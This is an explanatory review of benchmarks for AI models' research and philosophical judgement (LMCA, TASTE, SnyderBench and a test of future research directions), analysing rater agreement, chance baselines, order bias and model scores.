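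The researchers also removed the encyclopedia passage from the questions about conclusions. Scores barely fell and often rose, apparently because the models already knew these classic arguments. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a model can apply a principle to a new case. The AI judge also agreed only moderately with a human grader. The researchers have not yet given the test to people, so nobody knows what a good score is.

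### Rating objections to an argument

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones. It focuses on conceptual questions, such as whether utilitarianism is true, which have no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for finding one. People can still make progress on these questions through argument. For example, utilitarians and their critics can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of good is irrelevant if the utilitarian has explicitly limited the theory to finite cases.

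Each item in the dataset consists of a position text and a critique of it. Raters give the critique scores from 0 to 1 for the following:

- centrality, or how much the point under attack matters to the position;
- strength, or how well the attack on that point succeeds;
- correctness and clarity;
- dead weight, the share of the text that does no critical work;
- whether it sticks to a single issue;
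- its overall quality.

One position text claims to derive an "ought" from two purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports a belief, which Aunt Dahlia could hold even if Bertie had no such duty.

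According to another critique, the "ought" is in the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true then, among other things, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that the first premise describes a belief, but then treated the "ought" inside the belief as though the premise asserted it. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought.

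These are ratings of finished critiques, so most of them are closer to grading than to problem evaluation. The centrality rating is an exception, because a philosopher with a week to revise a paper has to decide which objections are worth answering, and a correct objection to a side remark can usually wait.

### How closely the raters agreed

To test how much the ratings depended on the rater, four to six people independently rated a set of 52 critiques, though two of them rated only part of it. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, and were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed.

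Cooper and colleagues used a weighted mix of the scores to measure how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average. The distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 study, was 0.169 away. The comparison somewhat favours the people, since each person's own final ratings are part of the average. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found in *TASTE* that discussion also helped experts agree about research proposals.

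The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has since grown to 560 position texts and 1,461 critiques. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, and a small group of colleagues checked a sample by rating it too, so the reference standard is mostly one person's judgement. Philosophers with other training might agree with one another just as closely and still rate the critiques differently from this group.

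Another problem, Cooper and colleagues suspect, is that a model could score well just by picking up on surface cues. In the 2025 version, long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong, while critiques by models were disproportionately weak. The raters did not see who had written a critique, but it was often obvious. Scoring a program that used only length and signs of machine authorship would show how much of a model's score is possible without understanding the argument.

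### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, the same researchers combined LMCA with two other tests. The table summarises their design, as described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | What the model does | Reference standard | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates critiques of position texts | Expert ratings | 60% | 85 |
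| ACCoRD | States probabilities or preferences on related questions | Logical consistency | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | Answers checked by a second expert | 20% | About 100 |

Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Noise in the experts' ratings limits the score to about 85, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.72.

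The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August, 73.6 ± 2.1. Little of the remaining gap comes from decision theory, where models are already close to the ceiling. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of those questions correctly, compared with 40% for guessing. Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

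Extended reasoning did little to help models judge philosophical critiques. For the 2025 version, the researchers counted how often a model ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the human rater had scored far apart. Random ratings had an error of 0.173 and GPT-5 had an error of 0.080. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both changes within the margin of error. On the board games, however, the better reasoning models were far more accurate about payoffs. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to philosophy.

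METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers but did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. This weakness in judgement seems to be shrinking, however. On the same task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

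### If there is no correct answer

If moral and philosophical questions have no correct answers, these scores may not measure good judgement. This concern applies to some extent to LMCA, which scores agreement with a few experts, but much less to tests that look for contradictions, because two incompatible answers can't both be right.

ACCoRD applies this idea by asking one copy of a model for the probability of a claim and another copy for the probability that the claim and a second one are both true. If the first answer is 30% and the second is 40%, the model has made a mistake, because two claims can't be more likely to both be true than one of them alone. Models wrote nearly 14,000 such constraints, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves. Consistency is a minimal requirement, though. A model that gave every claim a probability of 50%, without evaluating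 any of them, would pass this particular check.

Researchers can also test whether a model's reasons are relevant, although moral theories disagree about what is relevant. Kierans and colleagues' definition of the norm problem avoids much of this difficulty by fixing the theory first. For example, a Kantian can see that a utilitarian assessment of a new road is bad by utilitarian standards if it leaves out the people whose homes the road would destroy. Researchers can also check how the model's assessment responds when the facts change. It should become more favorable if the planners reroute the road around the homes, but stay the same if they only rename it.

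These checks measure how well a model reasons from its principles, not whether those principles are right. A model could pass them all and still start from principles that most people find monstrous. DTBench has a separate set of 130 questions about a model's attitudes, such as what to do in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes after a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the choice. As Epoch AI notes, these questions have no objectively correct answers, so they don't count towards the score.

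The raters' discussions suggest that people can agree on how strong an argument is without agreeing on its conclusion. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether it was correct. By the end, only three large disagreements remained among the 52 critiques. One was about how to interpret a text, and another was about whether a position had already accounted for the objection. The third was about how compelling an intuition was, and it is hard to see what further argument would have settled it.

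## AI safety proposals: matching experienced researchers

TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) tests judgement at an earlier stage than LMCA, where the philosophical critiques were finished before anybody rated them. It tests whether a model can judge which of two research projects somebody should start. Baig and colleagues chose AI safety, the study of how to understand and prevent harm from AI systems, because much of it has no result that a computer could check. Some of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. The reference standard is therefore what experienced safety researchers preferred.

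### From 93 seed proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these proposals to questions that might have prompted them. One question concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will read. The imagined questioner says that the defences score well on their benchmarks but new kinds of attack keep getting through once the model is in use, and asks what research would help.

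The researchers added some questions and kept 45. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals in batches of four and picked the best of each batch, leaving 20. A model then rated how closely these resembled the human-written proposals, as a rough measure of quality. An AI agent used the ratings to choose three proposals per question, with human feedback on how varied the choices were. This left 135 proposals of a few hundred words each.

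Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher). For each question, four of them scored the three proposals and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for individual rating and four for discussion.

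To enter the benchmark, a pair of proposals had to pass three filters:

- one researcher had rated both proposals with strong confidence after discussion;
- that researcher's two scores differed by at least two points;
- neither proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

The first two filters left 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them. The third filter cut the set to 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 of these pairs and different questions in the other 74. The correct answer for each pair is one researcher's preference. Two researchers supplied 38 and 27 of these answers, so a score on TASTE mostly measures how well a model matches those two people's preferences.

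### What discussion changed

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The table shows how often they agreed about proposals for the same question.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

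The rise from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues report therefore combines discussion with the restriction to strong confidence. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which fell from 53% to 49% across all confidence levels. This fits earlier research on peer review. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) summarises studies in which discussion made the members of a group agree more with one another but not with a second group reviewing the same work. If Baig and colleagues had measured agreement only between discussion partners, they might have mistaken this effect for better judgement.

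Among strong-confidence preferences, agreement rose from 59% to 68% after discussion. These figures rest on only 70 and 58 comparisons, so the difference could easily be luck. The evidence is better for proposals at least two points apart, where agreement rose from 46% to 83%, although there were even fewer comparisons (26 before discussion and 18 after). Averaging the discussion partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have had an effect beyond pooling their scores. It may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were well founded.

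Baig and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A short conversation can clear up these problems, which make up about a third of the total. It is less likely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% in which researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

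### Why 77% is a rough baseline

Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, so the team simulated one who had. For each proposal, they randomly drew a score given by a researcher who had not discussed it with the person who set the answer, then checked which proposal scored higher. They could do this for 85 of the 92 pairs, and the other seven produced only ties.

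This method probably understates agreement, because the two scores may come from different people, one of whom may mark more harshly. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. But the method's estimate also ranged from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs they randomly dropped under the third filter. They justify the filters by showing that agreement rose within this same set of ratings, so it might be lower with new researchers and proposals.

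The human figure comes from researchers who had talked to a colleague, while the models answered alone. A closer comparison would use their solo ratings of the same 92 pairs. Across all the proposals, the researchers' solo ratings agreed barely more often than chance.

A model could score above the 77% human baseline. Suppose each researcher has an 87% chance of picking the proposal that most experts would prefer. Two such researchers would make the same choice on about 77% of pairs (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single researcher on 87% of pairs, ten points above that baseline.

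### Committees that reviewed the same papers

Experts disagree about finished papers too. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review the same 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%.

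TASTE's final pairs also have a disagreement rate of 23%, but chance alone would produce less disagreement at NeurIPS. NeurIPS rejects most papers, so two committees that accepted papers at random would still agree on many rejections and would disagree on only 35% of papers. People guessing between two proposals would disagree half the time. A rate of 23% is therefore about a third below chance for the NeurIPS committees (12 of 35 points) and just over half below chance for the filtered TASTE pairs (27 of 50).

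Converting other results into choices between two items makes them easier to compare. If two sets of scores are bell-shaped and have a correlation of *r*, they favour the same one of two random papers with probability

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two first-round reviews of the same ICLR paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 for the 2027 conference. By this formula, two reviewers would have made the same choice about 59% of the time in 2023 and 56% for 2027. The NeurIPS committees' final scores had a correlation of 0.586, which gives 70% agreement. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) measured disagreement directly. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author's ranking of the two disagreed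 with the decision 34% of the time.

| Whose judgements | Same choice between two items |
|---|---|
| TASTE researchers before discussion, any confidence | 53% |
| Two ICLR 2027 reviewers (calculated) | 56% |
| NeurIPS authors and the committee's decisions | 66% |
| TASTE researchers after discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| Two NeurIPS 2021 committees (calculated) | 70% |
| TASTE's final pairs | 77% |

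The comparison is loose because conference reviewers read whole papers and a committee averages several reviews. Still, it suggests that the researchers' first impressions of TASTE's proposals were about as noisy as conference reviews, and that the filters selected pairs on which people agree unusually well.

To reduce disagreement, Baig and colleagues recommend that future raters stay within their narrower areas of expertise. But in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 grant reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that specialists disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few eccentric raters would not help much either. Adding raters might help. From the low reliability of single reviewers in earlier studies, Hesselberg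 and colleagues calculate that an application would need between 6 and 15 reviewers to reach an acceptable standard of reliability. Low agreement isn't inevitable, since *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the reviewers of a European Union grant scheme.

### What the models scored

The models saw two proposals and the instructions that the researchers had received, and had to give the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first proposal higher. Baig and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, with and without the motivating question, and averaged the probabilities into one verdict.

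Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of the 19 models, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest, at 41%. The average was 52%. Two of the most capable models in the test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 51% and 48%.

With 92 pairs, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points

About 95% of scores from guessing would fall within two standard deviations of 50%, or roughly between 40% and 60%. All 19 models are inside that range or at its edge. Fable 5 got about 55 answers right, nine more than expected from guessing. A single guesser would do at least that well about one time in 25, but the best of 19 independent guessers would do so about half the time. The models often make the same mistakes, so they are not 19 independent attempts, but the highest of many scores still has to be further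 above 50% to be evidence of skill than the score of a model chosen in advance.

The true range is wider because some proposals are repeated. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that happens to share the researchers' opinion of one of them can get up to ten pairs right at once. If each of the four always won or always lost in the answers, a model that gave every proposal an arbitrary score and always preferred the higher one could easily have an accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 65%. These four proposals raised the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model. It scored 56% overall but only 40% on the 52 pairs without them, so it must have got about three-quarters of the other 40 right.

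Fable 5 did better on those 52 pairs, scoring 62%. Baig and colleagues describe its overall score as narrowly above chance, which is fair if the emphasis is on "narrowly". The scores can't rank the leading models, since Fable 5 and Kimi K3 are only about one pair apart. The order also changed when Baig and colleagues asked models to judge which proposal was stronger instead of predicting a researcher's score. Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

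The evidence that Fable 5 falls short of the researchers is stronger. The 17-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error, assuming the pairs are independent. With 400 independent pairs, a score of 60% would also be clear evidence of some ability.

The way Baig and colleagues made the proposals may have put some models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6, which scored 45%, had already discarded the proposals it rated worst, so the remaining differences were partly ones it had missed. Models that tend to miss the same differences would struggle for the same reason.

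Models have also scored near chance on a test other than TASTE. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choices that arise during long tasks, and they averaged about 51% on each of its two sets of research choices. The newest model with a published TASTE score appears to be Opus 5, from July 2026, so it is unclear whether later models do better. METR found that newer models had improved at designing AI evaluations, which gives some reason to expect that they do.

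### Effort and examples

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum. In a harder version, where the model scores each proposal without seeing the alternative, it rose from 46% to 58%. A gain of 12 points is only about 11 pairs, but the similar rise in the second format makes luck a less likely explanation. Fable 5 was the only model that improved in both formats. For most models, longer reasoning did not bring their choices closer to the researchers', much as it did little to improve ratings of philosophical critiques.

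Showing models how researchers had rated other proposals had mixed effects. The table gives accuracy without the researchers' instructions or example ratings, with one of the two, and with both.

| Model | Neither | Instructions | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
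| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

Kimi K3's 66% is higher than any model's main score, but it is the best of several dozen combinations of model and prompt. The models' written reasons suggest they used the examples to identify a researcher's habits. In one explanation, the model described a researcher who usually gave a 3 and marked down projects that relied on synthetic data, then checked the new proposals against that profile. This approach can raise a model's score without improving its sense of which project is worth doing, and it would fail on a kind of project the researcher had never rated.

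### Order and the wording of the question

Reversing the order of two proposals shifted Qwen3.7-Max's probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points and Fable 5's by 4, though order should not affect which proposal is better. Some of Qwen3.7-Max's shift is general inconsistency, since its answers moved by 16 points when Baig and colleagues asked again in the same order.

Averaging a model's answers across the two orders cancels its bias toward one position, but doesn't make it better at judging the proposals. Suppose a model gives whichever proposal comes first a 60% chance of being better. Each proposal then averages 50% across the two orders, which counts as half a correct answer, the same as a guess. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower on TASTE even after averaging. Order bias also appears in other tests of judgement.

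A second bias affected pairs of proposals for the same question. The instructions told both the researchers and the models that every proposal answered its question well enough and that they should judge the project itself, but the models often favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly. In the prompt-injection case, for example, two invented proposals might be to update the benchmark with attacks that had got through and to study why models obey instructions in an email at all. A researcher might consider the second more valuable, while a model might reject it for straying from the complaint about benchmarks.

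Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 classify the reasons five models wrote for their verdicts. It attributed 42% of verdicts on same-question pairs to the motivating question, compared with 5% on the other pairs. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it judged 69% of different-question pairs correctly, but only 31% of same-question pairs. Hiding the question raised the five models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so this is a gain of about three pairs per model, and any single model's result is weak evidence. However, 16 of the 19 models improved when they could not see the question.

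This habit is often what users want, since someone who asks for help with a benchmark usually wants the benchmark fixed. It becomes a problem when a research leader asks a broad question, gets several proposals and wants to know which project the team would learn most from. This resembles the same-question pairs, on which the models did worst.

The models also gave little weight to novelty, which the researchers favoured. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own importance ratings (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings hardly predicted the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings predicted the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no connection with the models' own choices. The models failed to use relevant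 information they had, as did the small models that correctly identified a character's beliefs but still mispredicted the character's behaviour. A user who shares these researchers' tastes might learn more by asking a model which idea is more novel than by asking which is better.

### Easy or conventional cases

The benchmark's filters are less strict than its aim of high agreement suggests. They depend on one researcher's confidence and scores, and Baig and colleagues did not remove pairs because others disagreed. On 16 pairs, most of the held-out researchers' simulated preferences went against the benchmark's answer. This weakens the possible objection that the benchmark keeps only easy cases, while real research decisions are usually close.

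However, the filters favoured pairs that set a weak proposal against an acceptable or good one. Of the 50 proposals in the benchmark, 25 received a 1 or a 2 and only two received a 5, and the scores in a pair must differ by at least two points, so most pairs were of this kind. TASTE therefore tests whether a model can reject poor ideas much more than whether it can identify an outstanding one. Reviewers seem to find rejecting poor ideas easier. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. A model that reached 77% on TASTE could still be poor at choosing which of two strong projects to fund.

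That makes the current scores more worrying. If people found these pairs fairly clear and the models did little better than guessing, there is no reason to expect the models to do better on pairs that are harder to judge.

The objection that the test rewards conventional taste is harder to answer. The agent that chose the proposals preferred those resembling existing human work, and Baig and colleagues say this made the proposals better but less novel. The ten raters came from two organisations, a research fellowship and a safety research centre, so they may share fashionable views as well as knowledge. A model with sound but unusual taste would lose marks. Cortes and Lawrence write that "Consistency does not imply correctness". For example, two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly, whether or not those papers were the best.

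Pressure to agree can make decisions worse. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated how ICLR reviewers' scores converge after discussion, but gave the simulated reviewers no new information about the papers. For 2024, agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged among the best 32% fell from 62.8% to 59.6%. The simulation doesn't show that TASTE's discussions did harm, because real discussions do bring new information, as when a TASTE researcher learned of earlier work. But higher agreement alone doesn't show that the discussions improved the researchers' judgments.

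Baig and colleagues also tried a less controlled test. In December 2025 a model wrote 40 proposals, and they entered the two they liked best in the real selection for the fellowship, against human-written ones. The selectors weren't told that a model had written them, and didn't notice. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, so even the researchers didn't reliably pick strong proposals. A system that could do so would be valuable, because a model can write 40 proposals quickly.

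## Research questions: political science proposals and authors' next steps

A TASTE proposal contains both a research question and a plan for answering it, so a researcher who marks it down may dislike either. Hall and Myers (2026) scored the two separately in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*. Their test, SnyderBench, also requires models to come up with the questions themselves instead of choosing between two.

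Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, and more than 260 of the 285 proposals were usable. As examples of good taste, Hall and Myers gave the models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a Harvard professor of history and political science and one of Hall's former advisors.

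Graders then compared pairs of proposals without knowing where they came from. A model had written one, and the other was a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers. Some graders were language models. Others were PhD candidates in American politics, whom Hall and Myers chose partly because they didn't know Snyder's work well. The graders answered two questions about each pair:

- identification: which design would answer its own research question more convincingly;
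- contribution: which proposal would teach us more about something important in American politics, assuming nobody knew the answer yet.

### Why design and question need separate scores

A research design has good identification if it can separate cause from coincidence. For example, a researcher might want to know whether holding office makes politicians richer. Comparing politicians with other people is a weak design, because people who run for office may have been on their way to wealth anyway. Comparing candidates who narrowly won with candidates who narrowly lost is much stronger, because luck played a large part in who won. Political scientists call this a natural experiment.

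A study can also have a strong design but a dull question. If a county randomly assigned blue or black pens to its polling stations, a researcher could measure the effect of ink colour on turnout very well but would learn little about politics. In the formula for expected worth, the design mostly affects the chance of getting a trustworthy answer, and the question determines how much that answer is worth.

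The opposite case, a good question without a good design, is a practical problem for research funders. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) imagine a researcher who wants to know how well AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no established dataset or agreed measure of success, so the researcher might spend the first year creating them. A rival studying a popular English-language system already has both. A panel could reasonably call the rival's project more feasible, but if panels always decide this way, the lack of earlier research will keep the smaller language poorly studied. A single score for each project would hide this problem.

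*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) includes picking interesting problems in its definition of research taste, but it gives every model a fixed problem and measures how well the model designs experiments and interprets the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the human experts on these tasks, but it could still be poor at picking problems.

### Better designs, but mostly not better questions

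Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although the two groups usually differ in other ways too. From January 2026, almost all the new models beat the published designs, because they had learned to look for natural experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its design comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a report on the test from the Chinese technology site DoNews.

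The models did much worse on the questions. No model from before 2026, and no OpenAI model from any year, won more than half of these comparisons. 杨 reports that Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model whose questions clearly beat the published ones. GPT-6.2 Astra produced excellent designs but scored lower on questions than some less capable models.

The design result is impressive, but the comparison favours the models, partly because some of Snyder's papers are decades old and standards have changed since. In *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026) classified 91,632 articles from 2003 to 2023. They found that studies using natural experiments and similar sources of variation had become more common and that other researchers cited them more. A model trained on recent papers has had many more such designs to learn from than somebody writing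 in the 1990s had.

Snyder also had to carry out his designs with existing data, whereas a proposal only has to convince a grader. A promising natural experiment can fail because nobody kept the records, or because the lucky and unlucky groups turn out not to be comparable.

The comparison of research questions favours Snyder, because his highly cited papers are the successes of a long career and their questions had years to prove fruitful. The models' proposals went through no such selection. Hall and Myers would like to test models against ideas that Snyder has not yet published, which would be fairer on both counts.

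### Graders who did not agree

Hall and Myers also found that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. This limits what the question scores can show, because the noise ceiling may be close to chance. For comparison, Baig and colleagues estimated 77% agreement on TASTE's final pairs, though only after discussion and filtering.

However, disagreement among graders can't by itself explain why the models lost, because if all the graders had picked at random, every model would have won about half its comparisons. Graders can generally prefer the published questions and still disagree about individual pairs. Suppose two graders each prefer the model's question in 35% of pairs, and their choices are independent. They would agree on 0.35² + 0.65² ≈ 55% of pairs, the rate expected by chance given those preferences, but the model would still lose 65% of its comparisons.

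Scores like these would show that graders tend to prefer Snyder's papers, but not that the graders can tell a model's good questions from its bad ones. The preference could come from anything the condensed papers have in common, such as broader topics or a plainer style. The language models among the graders could also have strengthened it, since AI judges may share a bias.

Fable 5.1's success in the comparisons is also weak evidence of better taste, because there is no agreed standard. It was the only exception among 19 models, which could be luck, especially as the newer Fable 5.2 did not clearly beat the published questions.

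### Why the questions might have lost

Hall and Myers don't claim to know why the models' questions did badly. Models may not have learned yet what makes a question in political science important. If so, later models should improve, as they did on design, and experienced political scientists should agree on which questions are better.

It is also possible that question quality is not a meaningful concept in a subject as fuzzy as politics, so there is nothing for a model to learn. The graders' disagreement fits this explanation, but they may also have disagreed because, as PhD candidates, they hadn't yet developed the judgement. Having experienced researchers grade the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

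Hall and Myers also suggest that a research question may be what the economist Alex Imas calls a relational good, something people value partly because a person made it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-generated art. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies there are.

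This idea fits SnyderBench poorly. The bidders were told how much AI had contributed, but the graders did not know who had written each question, so they could favour human questions for being human only if they guessed the source. Ownership also matters less, because thousands of people can work on the same question. Researchers could test the idea by randomly labelling the same questions "human" or "AI" before showing them to graders. If the "human" label raised the ratings, authorship would be part of what people value.

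The task may also have made the questions worse. Models had to supply a credible design along with each question, and good natural experiments are rare. A model that starts from a clean natural experiment and then picks a question the experiment can answer will often end up with a narrow one. That would explain why GPT-6.2 Astra did so well on design and so poorly on questions. Asking models for questions alone would show whether the questions improve.

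### Predicting the authors' next step

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, avoid the need for graders by using the suggestions for future work that researchers include at the end of many papers. They give a model a project's goal and main results, then ask which of two directions the project should pursue next. The project's authors suggested one direction, and the other comes from a different paper.

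One project trained AI agents to answer scientific questions by searching biomedical papers. Its authors suggested either giving the agents tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations from paper to paper, or letting human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

The test has 80 such pairs from 19 machine-learning papers. The papers were published between December 2025 and February 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them. For each paper, Trehan and Chopra took alternatives from the five most similar papers in their collection and kept those about as long as the authors' suggestion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reworded all the suggestions in a standard form and checked that each alternative was plausible and different from anything the authors had proposed.

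### Scoring a choice in both orders

A pilot with three options showed how much order could matter. Qwen3 Max picked the authors' suggestion 26% of the time when it came first and 69% of the time when it came last. In the main test, Trehan and Chopra therefore used two options and showed every pair in both orders. Each pair has one of three outcomes:

- author alignment: the model picks the authors' suggestion both times;
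- stable divergence: it picks the alternative both times;
- unstable choice: its answer changes with the order.

Tossing a coin for each answer gives author alignment in ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs, stable divergence in another 25%, and an unstable choice in the remaining 50%. A model that always picks the first option scores 0% on author alignment, because it picks the authors' suggestion in one order and the alternative in the other. If each answer were scored separately, this model would pick the authors' suggestion half the time, the same as the coin.

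The table shows results for the eight models, then for four rules that involve no judgement of worth. The last column is calculated from the others and gives half credit for an unstable choice, so guessing scores 50%, as in other pairwise comparisons.

| Model or rule | Author alignment | Stable divergence | Unstable choice | Share of single answers matching the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76% |
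| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% | 64% |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55% |
| Tossing a coin for each answer | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always the first option | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
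| An arbitrary choice, kept in both orders | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| The option most similar to the context | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

All eight models score far above the coin's 25%, but that baseline is too low for a consistent model, because one that tossed a coin once per pair and gave the same answer in both orders would score 50% on author alignment. Llama 4 Maverick answered consistently on 64 pairs and chose the authors' suggestion in 36 of them, which could easily be luck. GPT-OSS-120B's 40 out of 69 could be luck too. The other six models favoured the authors' suggestions more often than chance would readily explain, although several pairs often come from the same paper, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

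### A simple rule that beats every model

Trehan and Chopra also measured how similar each option was to the goal and results that the model saw. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related meanings. The authors' suggestion was the more similar option in 64 of the 80 pairs. A rule that always picked the more similar option would therefore score 80% on author alignment, higher than every model in the test.

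This happens because, in each pair, only the authors' suggestion comes from the same paper as the context, so it tends to share more of that paper's subject and vocabulary. Similarity is a surface cue here because it indicates which paper a suggestion came from, not whether it is worth pursuing.

Trehan and Chopra argue that similarity is not a reliable guide because the difference is small, averaging 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.09. But the rule depends only on which option is closer. If the differences follow a bell curve with that average and spread, the authors' suggestion will be closer about 81% of the time, almost exactly what they found.

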